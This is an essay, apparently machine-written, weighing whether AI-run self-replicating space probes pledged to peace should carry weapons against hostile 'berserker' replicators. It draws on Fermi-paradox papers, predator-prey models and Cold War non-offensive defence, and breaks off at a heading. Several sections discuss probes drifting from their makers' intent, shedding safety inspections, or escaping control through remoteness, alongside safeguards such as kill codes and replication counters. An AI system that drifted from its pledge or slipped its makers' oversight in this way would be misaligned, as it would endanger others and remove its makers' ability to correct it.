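# Should a self-replicating probe pledged to peace carry weapons against hostile replicators?

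## Peaceful probes, berserkers and the question of weapons

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds at its destination and sends the copies on to other stars. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in theory how a machine could reproduce itself. Nobody has built one, but a civilization with a single working design could settle a galaxy without having to build each ship itself.

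Suppose a civilization sends out seeds, which are self-replicating probes run by AI. Each seed starts a settlement or an industry where it lands, and has a built-in pledge never to attack first. Weapons might protect the seeds from hostile replicators, which the literature calls berserkers, but they might also make peaceful neighbours doubt the pledge. Very little has been published on whether such seeds should be armed, so most of the arguments come from older work on why we see no aliens, the physics of fighting in space, and human arms control.

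### How a few launches could fill a galaxy

In *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, Freitas (1980) designed a probe in enough detail to estimate the masses of its parts. He started from Project Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society study of a fusion-powered flight past Barnard's star, and enlarged the ship so that it could stop at its destination and reproduce. Fully fuelled, it weighs about ten million tonnes, nearly all of it helium-3 and deuterium. It burns its engines for four years to reach 12% of light speed, coasts for 43 years, and spends about four more slowing down. It then orbits a small moon of a gas giant and lowers a 443-tonne package called SEED. Over the next 500 years, SEED builds an automated mining and manufacturing complex, which then produces one new ship every 500 years, with fuel from the gas giant's atmosphere. Freitas estimated that a full generation would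 take roughly a thousand years. He offered the design to show that such a probe was plausible, and it was well short of a blueprint.

A thousand years per generation is quick by astronomical standards. If the number of ships doubles every thousand years, it passes 100 billion, roughly the number of stars in the Milky Way, in 37,000 years. No ship could cross the galaxy in that time, so how fast the ships spread depends mostly on travel time.

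Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, had already estimated how long it would take to colonize the galaxy. He assumed expeditions at a tenth of light speed to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light-years, with each colony later sending out its own. Without pauses between voyages, the frontier would cross most of the galaxy within 650,000 years. Pauses as long as the voyages would roughly double that time. A civilization with a head start of even two million years, in a galaxy about ten billion years old, should therefore be here by now. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, credited Hart with the first published version of the argument "they are not here; therefore they do not exist".

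Hart was thinking mainly of colonists. The physicist Frank Tipler considered machines instead, first in a 1980 journal article and then in a short comment for physicists, *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist* (1981). He assumed that any species able to signal between the stars would eventually have a self-replicating constructor about as intelligent as a human being. Such a machine could explore the galaxy in under 300 million years, using rockets no better than those of the day. That is far slower than Hart's wave, but Tipler wrote that "one need only construct a few probes", because the descendants of the first to succeed would explore the rest of the galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) reprinted the passage.

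The radio astronomer Frank Drake thought even one launch would be absurdly expensive. In letters printed in *Physics Today* in March 1982, he reckoned that a ship of hundreds of tonnes travelling at a tenth of light speed would need as much energy as the United States produced in a century. Tipler replied there that a slow probe would cost between 3 and 30 billion dollars. In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman objected instead that a prudent species would never build such dangerous machines. Astronomers still use the name Hart-Tipler conjecture for the combined argument that no probes have come, so nobody ever launched any, and so there is probably nobody to launch them.

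*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) has since extended the conjecture by modelling any self-spreading technology that leaves a galaxy without observers like us. If the technology travels at a tenth of light speed and could first arise 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, about one launch per million galaxies is enough for it to have overrun half the universe by today. Whether or not the conjecture is right about aliens, the same arithmetic applies to peaceful and murderous designs, so the effects of a very rare decision or mistake can spread everywhere.

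### Where the berserkers came from

The murderous version began in fiction, with Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories. The first, "Fortress Ship", appeared in the magazine *Worlds of If* in January 1963, and he continued the series until 2005. His berserkers are automated warships left over from a war between two extinct species, the Builders and the Red Race. The Builders made them to exterminate the Red Race, and they succeeded. The Builders died soon afterwards, because they had either failed to make themselves immune or lost their safeguards through a malfunction. The berserkers have been crossing the galaxy ever since, destroying all life they meet. A single warship cannot reproduce, as one of Saberhagen's characters points out, but the whole complex can, because it includes automated shipyards.

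The stories also contain early versions of the positions on arming a peaceful seed. The Carmpan, a species incapable of direct aggression, help humanity against the berserkers with information and prophecy. Near its end, and too late, the Red Race built a weapon whose name appears to mean "anti-berserker berserker".

Scientists took up the idea during the quarrel over Tipler. In *The Great Silence* (1983), the astronomer and novelist David Brin set out to sort the competing explanations of why we see no aliens. He started from the same premise as Hart, that if ships can cross between stars at modest speeds, space-faring species "or their machine surrogates" should be all over the galaxy. He then tested each explanation against a principle of non-exclusiveness, which a lecture summary of the paper, *The 'Great Silence'*, describes as the assumption that diversity will prevail unless some mechanism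 enforces conformity. An explanation that says every alien species happens to prefer staying at home does badly on that test, because a single exception would refute it.

Brin considered two uses for self-replicating robots. Friendly ones would seek out young species and help them, which should make civilizations longer-lived and easier to find, and the galaxy's silence harder to explain. Deadly ones could explain the silence, because they would kill other civilizations. The lecture summary gives an example in which one species in 10,000 is paranoid or xenophobic. However common, curious and fond of travel the other 9,999 are, the galaxy still falls silent, because the machines kill each new civilization soon after it discovers radio. Brin wrote that "it need only happen once" for this to become the galaxy's settled condition.

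He concluded, in a passage that Science Frontiers' *The 'great silence'* (1984) quoted at length, that only two of the proposed hypotheses, deadly probes and "ecological holocaust", looked wholly consistent with both observation and non-exclusiveness. In the second, waves of settlers strip the worlds they occupy and then die out. He found both "depressing to consider".

This finding is weaker than it can sound, because Brin was checking whether hypotheses were consistent with the known facts, and a consistent hypothesis can still be very improbable. How likely berserkers are is a separate dispute. Brin also wasn't advising anyone on how to equip a probe. But his analysis does suggest that a seed can't rely on good behaviour by almost everyone to make the galaxy safe if one exception can copy itself.

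### Three kinds of hostile replicator

"Berserker" covers machines that have little in common, and a seed would need a different defence against each.

Some hostile replicators might be built to kill. In his popular essay *Xenology*, Brin credited the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford with a version in which a paranoid species fills the galaxy with replicating probes that listen for new radio traffic and home in on it with powerful bombs. The designers of such a machine would have expected resistance. It may imitate a harmless craft or strike from a great distance, and it has no reason to bargain. Radio silence gives the seed some protection against a machine that hunts by listening, but once the seed is found, its defences have to withstand an attacker designed for war.

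Other berserkers could start out as ordinary probes. Benford argued in his own letter to *Physics Today* that replicating machines "will mutate, just as life does", since no template guarantees perfect copying and cosmic rays would keep altering the instructions. One might even return home to destroy the biosphere there. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand made a related argument in 2005, summarized in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2019), that replicating probes would be subject to evolution, mutation and predation much as living things are. A malfunctioning replicator begins as one machine with civilian equipment, probably surrounded by healthy siblings. The best protection is therefore careful error-checking, siblings that inspect one another, and quick action while the faulty line is still small. However, the faulty machine may be a seed, in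 which case it would carry any weapon that its makers put aboard every seed.

A third kind of replicator, the scavenger, dismantles other machines for their material rather than out of hostility. Three other correspondents in the *Physics Today* exchange, Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj, predicted that von Neumann machines would eventually cannibalize each other, because a finished machine is a richer and handier source of material than raw rock. They expected any instruction against doing so to decay like other stored information. A seed can protect itself from a scavenger without winning a war, either by being harder to dismantle than the nearest asteroid or by reaching some agreement about who mines what. From a distance, however, a scavenger looks much like a rival, meaning another expanding civilization, or its probes, that could live in peace with the seed. Both arrive uninvited and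 start digging, but a rival would stop on learning that the rock has an owner.

### What the pledge promises

Every seed pledges never to attack first and passes the pledge on to its copies. A seed that keeps the pledge will not fire first on a rival or clear an inhabited world for its ore. The pledge leaves much else undecided.

Self-defence is hard to define because it can be unclear when an attack begins. Suppose an enemy fires a relativistic projectile, an object that moves at a large fraction of light speed and destroys by impact. A probe that waits for the impact may have nothing left to respond with, so it has reason to hit the projectile in flight. The launcher could have ten more projectiles ready, and whether the probe may destroy it too depends on what its designers meant by "first" when they pledged that it would not attack first.

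Defence of others is harder. If a berserker passes the seed and heads for an inhabited planet, it has done nothing to the seed. A strict reading of the pledge then bars the seed from intervening, while a generous reading lets it join any war in which it judges one side to be the victim.

A peaceful probe that carries weapons must also decide whether to strike first. A berserker that has just landed and begun to copy itself has attacked nobody, but it is also at its weakest, since ten doublings will turn one machine into 1,024. A probe that strikes this early is acting on a forecast that the berserker will attack, and anyone who does not share that forecast will think the probe has broken its pledge.

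The civilization at home cannot settle such cases as they arise. Freitas described each replicating probe as "an independent agent", and distance makes it one even if its makers don't want that. If a fault appears in a seed 1,000 light-years out, the news takes 1,000 years to reach home, and the correction takes another 1,000 to get back. In those 2,000 years the faulty seed's descendants, spreading at a tenth of light speed, could travel 200 light-years in every direction. At the density of Hart's 100 stars within 20 light-years, a sphere of that size holds about 100,000 stars. Benford proposed keeping the machines within a few hundred parsecs of home (a parsec is 3.26 light-years). This would give up most of the galaxy in exchange for some control, and would still leave delays of roughly 2,000 years at the edge.

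If the probe's home civilization can correct the pledge by radio, an enemy can try to forge a correction, and a rival has to wonder how long the pledge will last. Without such a channel, the designers must find the right wording before launch.

### A seed, a berserker and a wary rival

A hypothetical encounter shows why the choice is hard. A seed landed on a gas giant's moon 300 years ago and needs another 200 years to finish its factory. A rival ten light-years away has watched it through telescopes and received its pledge by radio. The seed now detects the engine flame of something braking towards its system. If the newcomer slows down as Freitas's ship would, it will arrive in a little under four years. It does not answer signals. It is a berserker, but neither the seed nor the rival can know that yet.

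An unarmed seed can only send its records home and go quiet. The berserker then takes it apart, gains a half-built factory and starts copying itself ten light-years from the rival.

If the seed has only protective defences, such as deep tunnels and interceptors that reach no farther than its own moon, it may hold the moon. But the berserker can then retreat to the comets, out of range, and multiply there. This delay helps the seed only if it can strengthen its defences faster than the berserker can build attackers.

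If the seed has long-range weapons, it can destroy the berserker while there is only one. Ten years later, the rival's telescopes pick up the flash. As far as the rival can tell, a machine that promised peace has destroyed a visitor that had done nothing, and the shot has vaporised the wreckage that might have proved otherwise. A weapon that can hit a ship across a planetary system may, with more power, be able to hit the rival's habitats. The rival would need 20 years to ask the seed for an explanation and hear the reply, and it may decide not to wait.

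If the silent visitor is instead the rival's own probe with a broken radio, the unarmed seed loses nothing, but the seed with long-range weapons has started a war by firing on it.

A crude rule, meant purely as an illustration, makes the trade visible. Let *b* be the chance that a seed meets a berserker and *s* the amount by which weapons raise its chance of surviving the meeting. Let *r* be the chance that a wary rival is within reach and *a* the amount by which weapons raise the chance that this rival destroys the seed. For small risks, weapons help the seed survive when

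*b* × *s* > *r* × *a*

With *b* at 1%, *s* at 50%, *r* at 20% and *a* at 5%, the left side is 0.5% and the right side is 1%, so the seed is safer unarmed. If *b* is 5% instead, the left side is 2.5%, and the seed is safer armed. The rule counts only the seed's own survival, not losses to the rival or to any third party that the seed might have rescued or endangered.

People who would send the seed without weapons give up *s* to reduce *a* to zero. Those who favour purely protective defences hope to keep most of *s* while adding little to *a*. Those who favour weapons that can retaliate and hunt accept a larger *a* to get the largest *s*, and usually add that berserkers left alone will go on to kill others.

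The disagreement is over four questions. The first is how likely berserkers are to exist, now or later, which determines *b*. The second is how much firepower a seed would need to raise *s* much above zero. The third is whether an observer light-years away can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and the protective answer depends heavily on this. The fourth is how much seeing weapons, or seeing none, would change what a rival believes about the pledge, and *a* depends on this.

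## The case for carrying no weapons

People who would send the seeds unarmed accept that some seeds will be destroyed. They argue that a population of replicators can survive such losses without fighting back, and that an armed probe is a likely ancestor of berserkers. The crude rule for weighing weapons treated *b*, the chance of meeting a berserker, as fixed. But if armed probes can turn into berserkers, arming the seeds raises *b*.

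### Outbreeding and outrunning an enemy

Losing a lone unarmed ship ends its mission, but a population of unarmed replicators can keep growing despite heavy losses. Suppose each seed that survives attack launches two copies before it wears out. If hostile replicators destroy 40% of the seeds before they reproduce, 100 seeds still leave 120 successors, and the population grows by a fifth each generation. If they destroy 60%, 100 seeds leave only 80 successors, and the population shrinks towards extinction. More generally, expansion continues as long as the probes replicate faster than they fail, according to *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025), which draws on *Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes and Runaway Growth Reconsidered* (Ashworth, 2022).

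Losses depend on how many seeds the enemy can reach. Chyba and Hand suggested that mutant probes might prey on the others and slow their spread. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, replied with a geometric argument that the mutants could not reach the probes that matter most. Predators on Earth limit prey populations by catching prey, but Wiley assumed that probes traveling at a tenth of light speed could not catch one another between the stars, so every attack would have to happen inside a planetary system. The healthy probes leave home in all directions at top speed, stop only to copy themselves, and send their offspring farther out. A mutant predator has the same engines and must also stop to copy itself.

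The prey therefore fill a growing disc centred on home, and the predators fill a second disc that starts later, from a point inside the first. If both grow at the same speed, the predators' disc always stays inside. Suppose both fronts move at a tenth of light speed, and a predator appears 500 light-years from home 10,000 years after launch, when the prey's front is 1,000 light-years out. Directly outward from where the predator appeared, predators reach each new settlement 5,000 years after its founding. On the opposite side of home the delay is 15,000 years, because they first have to cross the 500 light-years back. Delays in other directions fall in between, and the predators never catch up with the front. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) repeats the point that predators with the same top speed "would have a hard time catching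 their prey".

Wiley allowed for some exceptions. A predator that appears right at the front can block the region beyond it, which he called a predator shadow, and a ring of enough such predators could pen in the healthy probes. He thought mutations would be too rare for that to happen.

The assumption of equal speed is more fragile. Kipping used the same property in modelling how a technology spreads between galaxies, and stated that later fronts cannot outrun the original if they move at the same speed and start without delay. But a predator that seizes a finished factory saves the time it would have spent building one. With Freitas's 500 years for the factory, 500 more for the first ship and 100-year flights between neighbouring stars, a seed needs 1,100 years per hop and a predator that seizes factories needs only 600. A predator that starts 10,000 years behind gains 500 years on every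 hop. On the nineteenth hop it arrives 500 years after the seed, just as the factory is ready and before the first copy has left, and expansion along that line stops. An unarmed seed could prevent this by wrecking its own factory when it sees a hostile ship coming, because the predator would then have to build a factory itself and would also need 1,100 years per hop.

The geometric argument also applies only to predators that chase the seeds from behind. A predator that begins as a faulty seed starts behind the front, but berserkers from another civilization may already be ahead of it. In Brin's version of the deadly probes scenario, they have been almost everywhere for a very long time, so the seeds would be expanding into space the berserkers already occupy.

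Unarmed probes can escape pursuers only until they run out of galaxy to expand into. Wiley conceded that perfectly lethal predators would eventually wipe out perfectly defenceless prey in a finite galaxy, though he asked "why should we assume this anyway?" An unarmed seed comes close to meeting that assumption. On Hart's figures, the front crosses most of the galaxy within 650,000 years, and then the predators start to catch up.

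### When the predators catch up

Biologists model hunters and their prey with a pair of equations that bear the names of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. If *x* is the number of prey and *y* the number of predators, the simplest version is

d*x*/d*t* = α*x* − β*xy*

d*y*/d*t* = δ*xy* − γ*y*

The left side of each equation is the rate at which a population changes. In the first, α is the rate at which each prey copies itself, and β*xy* is the rate at which predators destroy prey. That term contains both populations because encounters become more common as either one grows. In the second, δ*xy* is the rate at which predators multiply by consuming prey, and γ*y* is the rate at which they starve or wear out. The two populations hold steady if *x* = γ/δ and *y* = α/β. From any other starting point with both present, they cycle. Predators multiply, prey run short, predators die off, and the prey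 recover.

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, used these equations to ask whether predation could thin out the probes enough to explain why we see none. He counted probes in thousands and time in millions of years, and set α to 0.6, β to 1.333, and δ and γ to 1. With these values, the populations at a single star that starts with 1,800 prey and 1,000 predators cycle every 8.6 million years. When Forgan capped the prey that one star could support at 20,000, the swings shrank until both populations held steady.

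He then scattered 500 stars through the galactic habitable zone, about 23,000 to 33,000 light-years from the galaxy's centre. He linked them into a network for probes to travel, with less traffic on longer links, and started prey and predators together at one star. When conditions were identical at every star, the whole network settled into equilibrium. With the outflow rate cut a millionfold, settling took between 200 and 400 million years, but the final totals were much the same. When he let the prey's growth rate vary from star to star, the cycles continued, with a main period of 8.77 million years. Varying the number of prey that each star could support made the cycles irregular.

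Prey probes persisted in every run of Forgan's simulation, sometimes outnumbering the predators. Forgan concluded that predation does not explain the absence of probes. Kipping relied on this result in 2026 to dismiss Sagan and Newman's idea that some civilizations might build machines to hunt down von Neumann probes.

Ellery also expects the populations to oscillate rather than go extinct, but discusses this only briefly and without a new simulation. Ellery gives the period as 2π√(τ₁τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the characteristic times of prey and predators. If τ₁ and τ₂ are taken as 1/α and 1/γ from Forgan's single-star run, the period is 8.1 million years, close to the 8.6 million Forgan found.

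Anyone who cares about the seeds will want more than for some of them to persist. With Forgan's values, the number of prey around a single star swings between about 320 and 2,300. In his capped version, it settles at 1,000, or 5% of what the star could support. Breeding faster would not help much, because the steady number of prey is γ/δ, which does not depend on their growth rate, α. The extra seeds would mostly feed more predators. If predators lasted ten times as long, γ would fall to 0.1 and only about 100 prey would remain.

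The prey survive at all because the predators starve without them. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, saw that this fits foxes and rabbits better than it fits machines. A probe that takes to eating other probes can presumably still mine asteroids, since its ancestors were built to do so. They therefore changed the equations to

d*x*/d*t* = α*x* − β*xy* − *Bx*

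d*y*/d*t* = δ*xy* − γ*y* + *Ay* + *Bx*

Here *A* is the rate at which predators multiply using raw materials, and *B* is the rate at which healthy probes mutate into predators. Chen and colleagues assumed that *A* exceeds γ, so that predators can multiply without prey, and that *B* is small.

With these changes the cycles vanish. The predators now grow whether or not they find prey, so their number eventually passes (α − *B*)/β, above which prey die faster than they breed. After that the prey can only decline. In the example that Chen and colleagues plotted, the two populations start equal, but the prey soon decline toward extinction while the predators keep growing exponentially. The outcome is the same if *B* is zero and the mutation happens only once.

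The two models have the same implication for the Fermi paradox, because in both the galaxy should be full of probes. Ellery cites Chen and colleagues for that point, but the oscillations Ellery expects depend on predators that need prey. The models disagree about what matters to a civilization that wants its pledge to last. Chen and colleagues call the predators' takeover "the wanted behavior" because they count a growing number of probes as success, but the probes that remain would be the ones that attack other probes.

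The revised equations describe a berserker built to kill better than Forgan's do. Its designers would be unlikely to make it depend on finding victims, and it could live off asteroids for as long as it had to wait. The equilibrium that looked reassuring for unarmed seeds therefore doesn't hold against such a berserker, the enemy they have most reason to fear.

The revised model gives little support to light defences, either. Armour that halves β doubles the number of predators needed to destroy the seeds, but the predators multiply exponentially and soon reach that number unless they run short of raw material first. To survive in the model, the seeds would have to destroy predators faster than the predators multiply, which means hunting them.

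Chen and colleagues, however, ignored the probes' locations and treated them all as one mixed population. When Wiley's geometry is added, the unarmed seeds do better for a while. They die out wherever predators have had time to multiply, but survive in a moving band near the front. Whether that counts as success depends on what the seeds are for. Little is lost if an explorer dies after sending home its survey. But a seed that founds a settlement is supposed to stay, and the survival of other seeds 1,000 light-years ahead does nothing to protect the people or archives there. Sending copies of the archives onward would preserve some of their contents, but would not save the inhabitants.

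### Armed probes as the ancestors of berserkers

Sagan and Newman objected to self-replicating probes of any kind, and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) still calls their warning "an important objection". Weapons add to the danger. A copying error, capture by an enemy, or gradual drift could turn a probe into a berserker, and an armed probe would already have working weapons when that happened.

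The chance of a copying error grows with the number of copies. A seed line that doubles 32 times reaches about 4 billion. Suppose a fault in the weapon controls gets past every check once per billion copies, these faults occur independently, and each one produces a rogue. The chance of at least one rogue is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is the fault rate and *N* the number of copies. This is about 98%. If the fault rate is instead one per 10¹⁵ copies, the chance is about 4 in a million.

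Both figures are illustrations, since nobody knows the fault rate of a machine that does not exist. The same sum also gives very different answers for larger populations:

| Copies made | One fault per billion copies | One fault per 10¹⁵ copies |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 98% | 4 in a million |
| 100 billion, about one per star in the galaxy | practically certain | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10¹⁷, if those 100 billion seeds replace themselves every 1,000 years for a billion years | practically certain | practically certain |

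An error rate that looks negligible during the first expansion may therefore be far too high for a civilization that wants to keep its seeds running. The calculation does not cover a mistake in the original design, because every copy would share it.

An unarmed line becomes an armed threat only if it both loses its pledge and acquires a working weapon design. Suppose that each fault happens independently, once per billion copies, and that descendants inherit whichever comes first. Over 4 billion copies, the chance that any line ends up with both is roughly one in ten million, against 98% for an armed line, which only has to lose its pledge. This is the strongest figure in favor of carrying no weapons, but it assumes that a seed could get a weapon design only by accident. An intelligent seed that has lost its pledge could design a weapon deliberately, and even an unarmed factory can build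 one. Leaving weapons off would then give others time to notice, but the odds of an armed rogue would be much closer to those for an armed line.

An enemy that captures an armed seed gets the weapon, the factory that makes more of them and perhaps the codes by which seeds recognize one another. It can then alter the seed deliberately, without waiting for an accident, and the seed's careful copying will pass the change on. *Foresight Institute's Self-replicating machines and risk*, a post by a nonprofit concerned with nanotechnology, calls self-replication "a poor criterion" for judging how easily a machine could run away or fall into the wrong hands. On that view, designers should ask what a thief could do with the machine, and an armed seed would be much more useful to a thief than an unarmed one.

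Drift is slower and may never involve an obvious fault. In a few sentences of a long review, Chyba and Hand (2005), in *Astrobiology*, warned against assuming that replicating machines would keep the behaviour their makers wanted, because "evolving entities often change to suit immediate needs of increased fitness". They offered no model and doubted that anyone could choose the parameters for one with confidence.

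Their remark was about predation in general, but it also applies to weapon controls. Suppose one line of armed seeds is slightly too quick to classify neighbours as threats. It could drive a neighbour off, take over its ore and make more copies than lines that are slower to classify neighbours as threats. Each step might pass inspection, since judging threats is part of an armed seed's job. An unarmed seed with the same bias could do little more than retreat too often.

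### The reply from careful copying

Tipler accepted that mutation was a danger but thought engineers could deal with it. Wiley revived his answer, which was that a machine can check its copied instructions against a checksum, a short number calculated from all the instructions, and leave inactive any copy that fails. He cited ordinary computer memory, which must refresh every bit thousands of times a second and still hardly ever lets an error through.

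Wiley also compared probes with living cells. Filling the galaxy takes about 100 billion replications, while a human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, or 100,000 times as many. Many people never get cancer, so he put the risk of a cancerous probe somewhere in the galaxy at about 1/100,000 of one person's risk, before good engineering reduced it further. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* also appeals to good design, arguing that evolution produced safeguards without foresight.

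The comparison with the body is less reassuring than Wiley suggested. The body's cancer rate is low partly because immune cells find and kill damaged cells, and unarmed probes would have no equivalent. The figure of 100 billion replications also covers only the first expansion. Seeds that replace themselves every 1,000 years would pass 10¹⁶ copies within 100 million years.

Wiley also suggested that a probe at least as intelligent as a human would notice if one of its offspring was badly abnormal. This supports carrying no weapons, since a parent could scrap a faulty copy before launch without them. But the safeguard works only if the parent is sound and the fault is detectable by then.

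In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben designed a more elaborate set of safeguards for replicators on the Moon. They would build the machines in a central factory, fix the settings of their neural networks so the machines could not learn while operating, and stop them from transmitting to one another. They would also make replication depend on supplies that humans control. The Moon has very little sodium or chlorine, so humans could halt production by withholding shipments of salt from Earth. The final safeguard is error-correcting code, which stores instructions with enough redundancy for the machine to find and repair damaged bits.

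Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, reviewed the supply cut-offs and the error-correcting code and judged that only the code would suit an interstellar probe. Ellery also proposes a counter modelled on telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten each time a cell divides. A seed would physically remove one memory cell from a strip at each replication and stop copying when the strip ran out. With two offspring per generation, 13 generations would give about 1.5 million machines. But Ellery found that counters can fail as they do in cancer, and letting each parent have two offspring requires a second counter that can also break.

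Error-correcting code protects a seed's information but not the hardware it has to build. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, pointed out that a probe can deteriorate "without a single bit being changed" in its computers. Its tools cut and weld with limited accuracy, and because they make the next generation's tools, the inaccuracies build up. Ribosomes have the same problem, since they build a cell's proteins, including those in new ribosomes. If production is accurate enough, the error rate stabilizes. Otherwise, each generation is worse than the last until production collapses.

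In Kowald's toy model, each generation keeps 95% of the previous one's function, and copying stops when function drops to 10%, which takes 45 generations. With stars five light-years apart, the probes never get farther than 225 light-years from home. Kowald acknowledged that engineers could build a probe accurate enough to avoid this, but he expected them to build a less accurate one because quality control takes time and extra machinery. Ellery disagrees and expects precise measurement and calibration to keep manufacturing up to standard.

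Slow decay could make armed seeds safer or more dangerous. A line that wears out after 45 generations cannot overrun the galaxy, but some of those generations will be dangerous if the part that stops a weapon from firing wears out before the weapon does. Inspections also slow copying, which creates a selection pressure that no checksum removes. A line that loses one of its inspections copies itself a little faster than the others, and if serious errors are already very rare, the loss barely harms it. Over many generations, such lines would come to outnumber those that kept all their inspections, unless the seeds check their checking equipment as strictly as everything else.

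Careful copying can make an accidental berserker very unlikely if the checks cover hardware as well as code and do not degrade, but it does not protect the probe against capture.

### Leaving weapons out of the copied design

A different reply is to leave weapons out of the design that each seed copies, and to add them only when a threat appears. Most copies would then never contain a weapon that could go wrong, and a thief would usually find only a factory. Opponents of weapons would get much of what they want, but they would have to accept that seeds may sometimes need to fight.

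The home civilization could transmit the weapon design on request, but the seed would have to be able to wait for the reply and recognize a forged one. A distant seed might wait 2,000 years for an answer, with less than four years' warning of an attack. The seed could instead carry the design in encrypted form and leave the key with neighbouring seeds. If they were ten light-years away, the wait would fall to 20 years. That is still too long, and it assumes that the enemy has not captured the neighbours.

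The remaining choice is to let the seed unlock or invent its own weapons. This is quick enough to be useful, but it relies on the seed's judgement, which a mutation or a hijacker may have changed. Chen and colleagues considered a kill code that would disable any probe whose sense of "self" had drifted too far, but advised against it because linking foraging to self-recognition makes it more likely that one mutation will upset both. A weapon lock that opened whenever a seed failed to recognize another machine as kin would have the same weakness, because damage to the recognition system would both make the seed mistake kin for enemies and unlock its weapons.

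All these arrangements also need a working factory. For its first 500 years, a seed of Freitas's design could not build the weapons, even if it received permission immediately.

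## The case for defences that cannot be used to conquer

A seed that must ask for weapons, or wait for its factory to make them, may not survive long enough to use them. Supporters of a middle course would equip the seed before launch with defences that are nearly useless for anything else. It could then defend its own moon but not take or destroy what belongs to others. Military thinkers developed this position during the Cold War and called it non-offensive defence.

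### An idea from divided Germany

In the 1980s, NATO and the Warsaw Pact faced each other across Germany with tank armies that could defend or invade, and each side took the other's tanks as signs of a coming attack. Diplomats had tried for years to agree on equal numbers, but the Cambridge economist Robert Neild came to think this almost hopeless. In the interview *Robert Neild (nonoffensive defence)* (Russian Peace and Democracy, 1994), he explained that "weapons are unmeasurable" and that each side always thinks the other has more. With the Danish peace researcher Anders Boserup, he took up an idea that the German Horst Afheldt was already working on, that balance would no longer matter if both sides switched to defensive forces.

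Boserup's name for the goal was mutual defensive superiority, and he wrote a chapter on it for Boserup and Neild's *The Foundations of Defensive Defence* (1990). If *D* is a side's strength in defence and *O* its strength in attack, two sides are safe from each other when

*D*₁ > *O*₂ and *D*₂ > *O*₁

For example, if the first side has a defensive strength of 10 and an attacking strength of 4, and the second has 8 and 5, neither can attack successfully, even though their forces are unequal. The second side could secretly have almost twice the attacking strength that the first believes it has, and the first would still be safe.

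Germans called this *strukturelle Nichtangriffsfähigkeit*, or structural inability to attack. By 1988 there were enough versions of the idea for the politician Karsten Voigt to publish a systematic comparison in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*. "Structural" means that the limit lies in the forces themselves. Galtung (1989) likewise distinguished offensive from defensive doctrines by what forces can do, whatever their owners say they are for. By that standard, a seed's pledge means little unless its equipment limits it to defence.

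In October 1987, Boserup, Neild and two colleagues wrote to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev to propose deep cuts in tanks, strike aircraft and long-range artillery, and a ban on ballistic missiles in Europe with ranges above about 50 km. Gorbachev replied that their approach was "very close to our understanding of the problem". The Federation of American Scientists printed both letters (FAS, 1988). In December 1988, Gorbachev announced he would withdraw 50,000 troops from Eastern Europe, disband six tank divisions and reorganize the remaining forces for defence.

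Knight (2026), in *Beyond pleasant lunches*, traces one way Western ideas may have shaped that decision. In 1987 a Soviet attaché in Bonn took the analyst Lutz Unterseher to lunch and asked for his unpublished papers. Knight could not establish who in Moscow wanted them. Gorbachev also had a strong economic motive, since the military consumed 15 to 25% of Soviet output. The Warsaw Pact collapsed soon afterwards, so nobody learned how well the reorganized forces would have defended it.

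### Designing a force that cannot invade

Banning offensive weapons and keeping defensive ones may not be enough. Bjørn Møller, in the opening chapter of UNIDIR's *Non-Offensive Defence in the Middle East?* (1998), called the distinction between the two meaningless. At the World Disarmament Conference of 1932, governments tended to label as "offensive" whatever weapons their opponents had more of. Defenders need tanks to drive out an invader, and attackers need anti-tank weapons. In 1974 the US Army scored tanks at 64 for offence and 55 for defence, and anti-tank weapons at 27 for offence and 46 for defence. Even a fortress can help an aggressor by freeing troops to attack elsewhere. Møller therefore judged a country's forces as a whole, by how far they could reach and what they could do there.

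The first design rule is to keep that reach short. The limit depends on how far a neighbour's main population centres lie from its frontier, which is less than 50 km for Israel and about 1,000 km for Russia.

Mobile units should also depend on fixed ones. Unterseher's study group proposed a "spider and web" defence, in which a network of small fixed positions covers the whole country and tanks move inside it. The tanks rely on the web, so they are very mobile at home but can hardly move abroad.

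The units should be small and scattered, so that no single blow can destroy many of them. Unterseher observes in *Variables of War* that would-be attackers look for an open flank or a structural weakness. Dispersal gives attackers fewer of these openings and less reason to strike first.

Finally, the force should have no means of holding foreign ground. Under Møller's rule, defenders may throw an invader out and occasionally chase him across the border, but they may not invade in return, because an army built for counter-invasion looks the same as one built for invasion. They can give up long-range transport and long-range strike weapons, which are among the most expensive things an army buys, and spend the savings on defence. Møller also ranked policies by timing, and counted preventive war as offensive even when the motive is defensive. By that standard, a seed that destroys a newly landed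 berserker before it has attacked anyone would be waging preventive war.

Other contributors to the UNIDIR volume were less hopeful. Gustav Däniker, drawing on Swiss studies from the 1980s, concluded that such defences would not work militarily. Shmuel Limone thought the Middle East could manage only a "less offensive defence", with smaller forces, lower readiness and more openness.

Space changes the argument in two ways. First, an army that cannot occupy land is a limited threat on Earth, but an attacker in space can destroy a habitat from far away without landing. The rule against holding ground therefore gives a rival very little protection, and most of it has to come from the limit on range. Second, each side in Germany wanted to stop and reassure the same opponent, but a seed has to reassure rivals and stop berserkers, which are built to kill and cannot be reassured by any amount of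 restraint.

### Drexler's active shields

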